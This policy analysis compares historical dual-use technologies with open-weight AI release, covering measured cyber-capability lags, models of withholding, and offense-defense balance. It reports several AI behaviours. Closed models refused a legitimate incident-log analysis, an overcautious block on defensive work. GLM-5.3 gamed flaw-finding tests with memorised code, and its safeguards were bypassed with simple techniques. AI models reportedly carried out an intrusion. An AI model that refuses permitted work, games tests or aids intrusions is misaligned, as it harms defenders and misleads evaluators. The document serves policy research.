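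In the roundtable, Cronin repeats a journalist's claim that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year. This is probably much too high. *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2011), a report by the Geneva Declaration on armed violence, estimated that about 526,000 people died violently each year, including deaths from bombs, knives and all other guns. The true number killed by Kalashnikovs is unknown but certainly large.

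Societies adapted poorly to the Kalashnikov. Governments could give their own soldiers the same rifle, and many have since bought back weapons or tried to stop smuggling, but a well-kept Kalashnikov works for decades. Nobody found a defence as cheap as the rifle that an ordinary village could afford.

Dynamite spread because private customers wanted it, but the Kalashnikov spread mainly because the Soviet government decided to share it, after keeping it from other countries for most of a decade. The Soviet Union stopped withholding the rifle as soon as sharing it served its interests, which is a reason to be wary of trusting states to withhold a weapon.

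### Objections to Cronin's theory

Matthew Ormsbee, an American air force officer, reviewed Cronin's *Power to the People* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and objected that its main examples were lethal from the beginning. Dynamite exists to blow things up and an assault rifle exists to kill people, so he thinks they are very different from social media, civilian drones and 3D printers. The objection is stronger for the rifle than for dynamite, which most customers used peacefully.

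Deborah Avant, a reviewer in Law and colleagues' roundtable, points out that nearly all of Cronin's criteria also describe technologies that do good. A cheap, simple and portable tool will appeal to a nurse as much as to a terrorist. The criteria may therefore predict which technologies will spread, but not how much harm they will do. Avant also thinks Cronin relies too much on states to keep order, even though governments can misuse the same technologies. Cronin replies that her book describes many abuses by states but focuses on non-state groups.

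Cronin chose dynamite and the Kalashnikov because of their outsized effect on political violence. She did ask why other explosives, such as guncotton and gelignite, never caught on in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. But a proper test would score many technologies on her criteria before checking which ones violent groups adopted, because it is easy to find reasons for a success after the fact.

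Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer, points out that Nobel had no idea who was using his dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer at every launch. Makers can now monitor some technologies even when millions of people have them. This matters for AI because the developer of a hosted model can similarly monitor its use, while a developer that releases a model's weights, like Nobel, cannot see who is using it.

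### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A computer that could try all 40-bit keys in one second would need about 18 hours to try all 56-bit keys and about ten billion billion years to try all 128-bit keys.

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon in its export rules because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies generally needed a licence to sell anything stronger than 40 bits abroad. Netscape therefore offered one version of its web browser to Americans and one with weaker encryption to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version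 in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

The rules were hard to enforce. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters then published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer.

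In 1993 the government also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while officials held a spare copy of every key. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption without giving the government access.

By then there were several arguments for relaxing the limits. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the limits drove customers away from American companies without keeping the technology from anyone. People also needed strong encryption to shop and bank online. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.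 In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, although the court later agreed to hear the case again. In January 2000 the government let companies sell ordinary encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a review, and it lifted most limits on open-source code.

Encryption now protects ordinary users' card payments, medical records and the contents of their stolen phones so routinely that few people notice it. The harm to police work took longer to appear. According to the annual wiretap reports of the American courts, state police encountered encryption in 41 wiretaps in 2013 and failed to read the messages in nine. In 2019 they encountered it in 343 and failed in 334. The mathematics had been available for decades, but between those years popular messaging apps began to encrypt everything automatically, so criminals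 no longer needed skill or foresight to use it. Other criminals use encryption to lock a hospital's or company's files and demand payment for the key.

Police adapted by going around the encryption. French and Dutch officers broke into EncroChat, a phone service popular with drug gangs, and read criminals' messages before they noticed. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 6,558 resulting arrests by June 2023. These operations take skill and time, so they help more against large gangs than against a lone offender.

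The old limits on encryption exports also caused some harm. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed them. The affected websites included that of the NSA, the American agency that had wanted foreigners to have weak encryption.

### Open-source software and Heartbleed

Supporters of open-source software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If anyone can read a program's code, somebody will spot its mistakes and somebody else will know how to fix them. Attackers can read the code too, so much depends on whether anyone well-meaning examines it.

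For two years, nobody noticed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that a large share of the world's websites used for encryption. A volunteer's mistake introduced the flaw in the version released in March 2012. It let a stranger make a server reveal pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or the server's secret key. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found the flaw separately, and on 7 April OpenSSL's maintainers announced it and published a fix.

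Zakir Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly to measure what happened next. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular sites with encryption had been vulnerable. The 100 most popular sites were all safe within two days, but attacks had begun within one day, so even a fast repair came too late for some. About 3% of the popular sites with encryption were still vulnerable almost two months later. Many operators who installed the repair never replaced the keys that an intruder might already have taken. Operators whom the researchers warned directly were nearly 50% more likely to make the repair, so warnings were a low-effort way to speed up defence.

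The known harm included the theft of about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of attacks before the announcement, but they could check only a few networks.

OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations before the Heartbleed flaw became public, even though some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Afterward, a group of these companies pledged nearly $4 million over three years for OpenSSL and similar projects. Open code had let strangers find the flaw and check the repair, but it had not given anyone a reason to pay for that work.

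Closed code would not necessarily have been safer. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft's Windows, whose code is closed, and kept it for its own use. Somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The next month, the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. In both cases, a fix was available that most victims had not yet installed.

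### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. From 2003 to the end of 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, and almost 60% of those patients died. Doctors probably missed some mild cases, so the true death rate may have been lower. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could.

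That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The American government had paid for both studies. The teams sent their papers to the widely read journals *Science* and *Nature*.

In December 2011 the NSABB, an American advisory board on biosecurity, made a nonbinding recommendation that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It feared that a hostile group or a careless laboratory would use the details, and it considered a possible pandemic too great a harm to risk. The editors agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work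 and later extended it to about a year.

Participants at a WHO meeting in February instead favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Most of the 22 participants were flu researchers or public health officials. They thought the results would help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they doubted that anyone could quickly set up a fair system for deciding who should see the missing parts. Structured access to AI models raises the same problem.

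The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It now supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help someone who wanted to cause harm, and could help countries watch for a pandemic. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained afterwards that the meeting's agenda and speakers had favoured publication.

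The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. Both papers were in print by the end of June 2012.

Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper. This is reassuring, but 14 years without a catastrophe don't rule out a small yearly chance of one. If that chance were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for all 14 years would still be 87%. The benefit is also hard to measure. Public health laboratories have looked for the changes the teams reported, but no one can show that this has prevented an outbreak.

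The institutions changed more than the scientific record did. In March 2012 the American government began reviewing the risks of certain studies it funded, so it could act before a paper existed. It stopped funding some research of this kind in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review process. Reviewing a study before it starts is much easier than withholding its results, because results can spread before publication. By December 2011, Fouchier had already described his work at a conference and other scientists had read both papers.

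### What sorts the cases

The four technologies, along with open-source software, differ in ways that matter more than how open each of them was:

| Case | How quickly people could defend themselves | How large a single harm could be | What remained scarce | Whether restriction was feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Over years, through laws and policing | Dozens of deaths | The explosive, which each attack used up | Largely, through makers and sellers |
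| Kalashnikov | Slowly and poorly | Dozens of deaths in one attack, far more in a war | Ammunition | Until the Soviet Union chose to share it |
| Encryption | Over years, by going around it | Mostly hidden crimes, sometimes a locked hospital | Almost nothing | Barely, outside the United States |
| Heartbleed | In days for large sites, months for others | Theft from many sites at once | Almost nothing | Only until the announcement |
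| H5N1 papers | Months for a first vaccine, longer to reach everyone | Possibly millions of deaths | Laboratories, virus samples and skill | Partly, and best before the work began |

Openness worked best where people could repair the damage quickly and no single attack could do much harm. Heartbleed was embarrassing and costly, but the largest sites were safe within two days. A virus that spread between people would leave no time for such repairs, so the NSABB had good reason to hesitate even though it thought misuse unlikely.

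When a weapon requires supplies that run out, governments can still restrict its use after it has spread. Bombers had to buy more dynamite for every attack, and rebels needed ammunition, so a government that acted late could still regulate the sellers. Someone with an encryption program or a model's weights can use the same copy indefinitely without returning to a seller. Dangerous biological findings fall in between, because a reader still needs a laboratory and a good deal of practice to use them, though AI might replace some of the practice.

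The cases also suggest that a restriction works only if whoever imposes it controls most of the supply. The Soviet Union at first controlled most of the supply of its rifles, but the United States never had that control over encryption, because mathematicians abroad could write their own. Open AI models are more like encryption now that developers in several countries publish them, although training a leading model still costs far more than writing PGP did.

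A capable AI model spans more than one row of the table. Its use for finding software flaws resembles Heartbleed, though it may find thousands of flaws at once, and its use in biology resembles the H5N1 papers. Publishing the weights releases both abilities unless the developer removes one first.

These four cases are not a representative sample. Historians write about dynamite because of the bombings, and computer scientists remember the limits on encryption because those limits failed. There is much less to write about when everybody shares a technology without incident, or when a government successfully restricts it before the public hears of it. A different four, such as pesticides, civilian drones, GPS and nerve agents, might make restriction look considerably better or worse.

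## How long withholding a model delays others

A developer that withholds an AI model's weights has much the same problem as the United States had with encryption in the 1990s, because its rivals are building their own models and some publish the results. Withholding the weights delays others only until a rival catches up, and the delay may be shorter for people who can steal or copy the model.

### The average lag

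Researchers usually estimate the capability lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes this easier by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, and Raschka's figure of 93 days in December 2026 is close to that earlier estimate.

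The choice of benchmarks can double the estimated lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions and answers end up in training data, so a model's score on them can overstate its ability.

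The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar pattern when it tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scores 91.4% on a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 92.9%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scores 41.7% and Mythos Preview scores 80.1%. The private test's secrecy may not fully explain why the gap is wider there, because the science questions have become too easy to separate the best models.

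### Tests of hacking ability

The lag in dangerous skills matters more than the average lag for deciding whether to withhold a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first analysis of the lag in hacking by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

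AISI also tested models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

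AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These results have several limits:

- AISI had only a few cyber ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.
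- The simulated networks had nobody defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms.
- AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- The 2025 figure comes from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, which makes the narrowing hard for outsiders to check.

The open models AISI tested had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. AISI warned that these July results could not show how soon open models would match the advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, which were among the largest in hacking that it had ever seen.

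### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The first evidence came within weeks, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is told about a flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 never built the most severe kind, which lets the attacker run any code they like, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

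Kimi K3 came closer on the 32-step network attack, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. A one-in-ten success rate may still be worth worrying about if an attacker can easily make many attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because they ran only a few tests. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure everything those models could do. The comparison therefore shows how far Moonshot was behind American developers, but probably exaggerates how far Kimi K3's users were behind ordinary customers of the American models.

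Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, after its two-week delay. A month later, Anthropic researchers reported that it could build complete attacks on its own, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview less than six months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the proliferation that Anthropic had expected when it restricted Mythos. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks that Anthropic devised, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time.

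Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants safety tests for open models, so independent results are useful. They support Anthropic's main claim but suggest a longer lag. CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

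The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attacks that each required several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the attacks were not identical. Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, which let it compare the altered program with the original. Such scores are a weaker guide to how well a model would do on a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code in this way too, so it is hard to say whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

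### Why a single figure misleads

Estimates for the same model can differ by several months. CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro about eight months behind in general ability, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Estimated lag | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
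| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI's parent agency |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Someone who wants to defend withholding can honestly cite eight months, and an opponent can honestly cite three or four.

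The lag also changes from day to day. If an open model is four months behind at release, the lag grows to six months over the next two months unless a better open model comes out. In July, Kimi K3 could not build a complete attack for any of the browser flaws in ExploitBench, but by September GLM-5.3 was building them. A forecast based only on the July results would have greatly underestimated the risk.

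The lag in months is also a poor measure of how much less an open model can do. Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also found that the length of hacking task a model can complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could. If progress became twice as fast, the same lag would mean that open models could handle tasks only a quarter as long.

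Most of these comparisons start counting when the closed model is announced or released, but its developer had it earlier and may already have used it for months. The lag therefore understates how long the developer has a capability to itself, though it is a reasonable guide to how long the public waits.

### How a withheld capability spreads

An outsider can get an equivalent of a withheld model in four main ways, and the developer has much more control over some than others.

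A rival can train its own model, and this may be quick once it has a good base model. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that all the improvement came from further training (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Withholding weights doesn't stop this, although limits on chip sales might slow it.

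If a rival company publishes a comparable model, everyone gets the capability, including people who could never have trained or stolen a model. American chip controls may slow a Chinese developer's training of its next model, but they can't stop the developer from publishing one it has already finished.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model at once, without paying to train it. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

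In **distillation**, a company without access to a hosted model's weights trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. This copies some abilities better than others, but it saves much of the work of developing them. In 2026 American officials and AI companies, including Anthropic, accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Chinese officials denied it.

The accusations are hard to check from outside. A company collecting training data can look like any other heavy customer, especially if it spreads its requests over many accounts. A model may also write like Claude or ChatGPT because it was trained on their text from the internet. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gives a small reason to doubt that distillation explains everything. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so few people could have collected its answers in bulk, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench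 within months. However, Z.ai could have used the answers of other American models, and its account of its training doesn't rule this out.

If others catch up mainly through distillation, developers could lengthen the lag by policing customer accounts better, without withholding anything more. If distillation contributes little, a crackdown would mostly inconvenience honest customers and smaller competitors.

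### Whom withholding delays

A government agency can try all four routes, while a volunteer who maintains a free program will probably wait for somebody to publish a model. Withholding may therefore delay the volunteer longer than the agency. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this concern. It has three groups:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as hostile states and organised criminals, who actively look for a substitute when a developer withholds its model.
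- **Ordinary defenders**, such as software maintainers and small organisations, who also look for substitutes but have fewer ways to get them.
- **Opportunists**, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.

Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ, at which its members obtain an adequate substitute. If λ is 0.95 a year, the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. The chance that someone is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

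Rates for different routes add up. Suppose an adversary's total rate of 0.95 per year consists of 0.60 from rival releases and 0.35 from theft and distillation. A developer that completely stopped theft and distillation would lengthen the adversary's average wait from about 13 months to 20. That delay is worthwhile, but the adversary would still eventually obtain a comparable model.

If a developer publishes its model, everyone has it immediately. The amount that publication adds for each group is therefore the chance that its members would otherwise still be waiting. Commey writes λS for the adversaries' rate and λD for the defenders', and sets them at 0.95 and 0.70. If the model is equally useful to everyone, with full use counting as 1, the results are:

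| Group | Rate per year | Average wait without release | Added by release at one year | Added at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

At one year, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. Commey says this is not by itself an argument for publishing.

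One reason is that opportunists gain the most. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in anyone else's. Release would then prevent 0.50 units of harm and cause about 1.39. If opportunists are so unskilled that they do only a tenth as much harm with the same model, the harm caused falls to about 0.49, almost exactly the amount prevented. These figures exclude any lasting damage that results because nobody can take the weights back. Whether release does more harm than good depends almost entirely on how much harm opportunists would do.

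The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. At these rates, defenders lose their advantage at one year if the capability is more than about 28% more useful to adversaries than to them. The rates could also be reversed. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly (1.5 a year) and adversaries slowly (0.2 a year), and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

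The case for release is strongest when a hostile state has already trained or stolen a comparable model, because withholding another one takes nothing away from that state and may leave defenders worse equipped. Even then, Commey would consider opportunists and irreversible losses before recommending release.

The measured lags cast doubt on some of these assumptions. Anyone with suitable hardware, including opportunists, can download a rival's open-weight model. Such models appear every few months, so the opportunists' rate is probably well above zero. If the average wait for everyone were half a year, the rate would be 2 per year, and release would add only 0.14 for each group after a year. Withholding would then delay all three groups briefly and about equally. Commey's model treats the groups' waits as independent, so it can't represent a single release that reaches all of them on the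 same day.

However, Commey warns against inferring the rates directly from the lags. A substitute must be good enough for the task, and a model that finds flaws well may be poor at repairing them. Its users must also be able to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so a small hospital might not be able to run it until long after it became available to download.

### The chance that a head start works

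Commey also calculates whether a defender-first window gives defenders a real head start. Selected defenders have to finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders finish at rate μ (the Greek letter mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. If defenders need half a year on average (μ = 2), the window also lasts half a year, and λS is 0.95, the first part is 0.68 and the second is 0.77. Multiplying them gives defenders a chance of about 0.52 of finishing first within the window. Commey's baseline has slightly faster defenders (μ = 2.5), which raises the chance to about 0.60.

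The same formula shows how much depends on the defenders' speed:

| Length of window | Defenders need 1 month on average | Defenders need 6 months | Defenders need 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 36% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 months | 89% | 35% | 10% |
| 6 months | 93% | 52% | 18% |
| 1 year | 93% | 64% | 26% |
| No limit | 93% | 68% | 34% |

A long window does little for slow defenders. If they need two years on average, even permanent withholding gives them only about one chance in three of finishing first. If they need one month, three months of exclusive access gives them nearly all the possible benefit. A developer that wants to protect the public may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by extending the window another six months.

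The calculation covers one typical deployment, and only among the defenders the developer selected, so it excludes organisations that were never invited. It also leaves out the possibility that defenders accidentally help attackers. A published fix can put people at risk until it reaches everyone's computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could read fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and build attacks from them for about $1,000 each.

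Commey then compares four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and release with few safeguards. With the baseline numbers, a window of 1.72 years comes out slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey cautions against treating this length as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the two-year maximum in the analysis. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities. A wider range of assumptions raised permanent control's share to 32.3%, and a narrower range cut it to 7.7%.

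Commey's favorable result for safeguards may overstate how well they work on models like GLM-5.3. Commey assumes in the baseline that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many casual users give up at the first refusal and never try such techniques. Still, safeguards this weak would probably deter less misuse than Commey assumes.

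Commey's rates are all illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured. Researchers don't know how long a hostile state or a small organisation takes to find a substitute, or how many people would misuse a model only if it were freely available. Some of this will stay secret, but the speed of defenders could be made public. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. If they recorded how many of those flaws they had repaired on users' machines by the end of August, and how long each repair took, researchers could replace at least one of the assumptions with a measurement.

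## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Withholding a dangerous model makes most sense if its release would help attackers more than defenders. Both can use the same model, so which side gains more depends largely on what they are fighting over. Researchers have a useful theory of this balance and fairly good tests of models' hacking ability, but much less evidence about biology or real-world harm.

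### What decides who gains

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research increases the harm from its misuse and when it reduces that harm. They wrote soon after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2. Many AI researchers were defending the release of similar models with arguments from computer security, such as that attackers would get the technology anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often held for software flaws but doubted they did for AI.

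How much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A state's best engineers may not need the help, and an amateur may not understand it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A paper with a new idea mostly helps experts, while code helps less skilled people. Releasing a model's weights helps people who could not afford to train the model themselves.

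The same considerations apply to defenders, but they also need a defence that works and a cheap way to get it to everyone at risk. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to customers over the internet. Fixing a weakness in physical locks is harder. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the weakness in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete protection was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time.

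Some knowledge is almost useless for defence. If India and Pakistan had both received designs for uranium enrichment plants in the 1960s, each could have threatened the other's cities, but the designs would not have helped either country build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to steal money. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects AI-made text or speech might help, but attackers can also use it to choose fakes that escape detection.

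"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. The paper deliberately leaves out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so its conclusion is not a complete case for secrecy.

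They also advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a risky publication because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This is nearly the opposite of judging a release by its marginal risk. The advice prevents many small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, but it works best when the field can act together. An American laboratory that withholds a model can't assume that Chinese laboratories will do the same.

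In 2020 people worried mostly about fake text and voices, so Shevlane and Dafoe had good reason to warn against borrowing disclosure norms from computer security. The comparison is more useful now that models can find flaws in software, but publishing such a model still differs from reporting a flaw, which tells the software's maker exactly what to repair. The model lets everyone look for thousands of flaws that nobody has reported.

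### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

An open release may improve attackers' and defenders' tools at the same time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In its simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment favours attackers when both sides have invested little and defenders when both have invested a lot. For example, if two countries with a long border have few soldiers, an invader can gather its troops where nobody is on guard, but this stops working once the defender has enough soldiers to guard the whole border.

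A made-up example shows how this might work for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance q of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that defenders have not repaired. If defenders repair every flaw they find, the chance that a given flaw lets attackers in is q × (1 − q), and the chance that they get in through at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10. If defenders repair in time only 80% of the flaws they find, q(1 − q) becomes q(1 − 0.8q).

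| Chance of finding each flaw | Attackers get in if defenders repair all they find | Attackers get in if defenders repair 80% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Better tools help attackers at first. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders a great deal, but only if they repair what they find. If one repair in five comes too late, attackers still get in 90% of the time, even when defenders find almost every flaw.

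People often install fixes late. In June 2026 Anthropic noted that a large fraction of the real harm from hacking comes from publicly known flaws that only some users have patched. The Heartbleed flaw was still present on some popular websites almost two months after the fix came out.

The assumption that the two sides search independently is also doubtful. Two people who run the same model on the same program will probably find many of the same flaws. A defender who runs it first can fix much of what an attacker would have found, which is a good reason to give defenders a model early. However, programmers keep adding new flaws when they change a program, so defenders can't stop after one thorough search.

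### The Hugging Face intrusion

Intruders broke into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters of machines over a weekend in July 2026 and accessed some internal datasets and login credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the log and the credentials in it inside the company, and finished in hours work that it says usually takes days.

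Open weights clearly helped the defender in this case, but it is less certain how much harm they prevented, because Hugging Face's own monitoring, which also used AI, had already detected the intrusion. A hosted model with an arrangement for approved investigators might have done the analysis just as well. Although Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models, it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency.

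The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that two OpenAI models carried out the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account on 16 July. Both were closed models, but an open model helped to investigate the attack.

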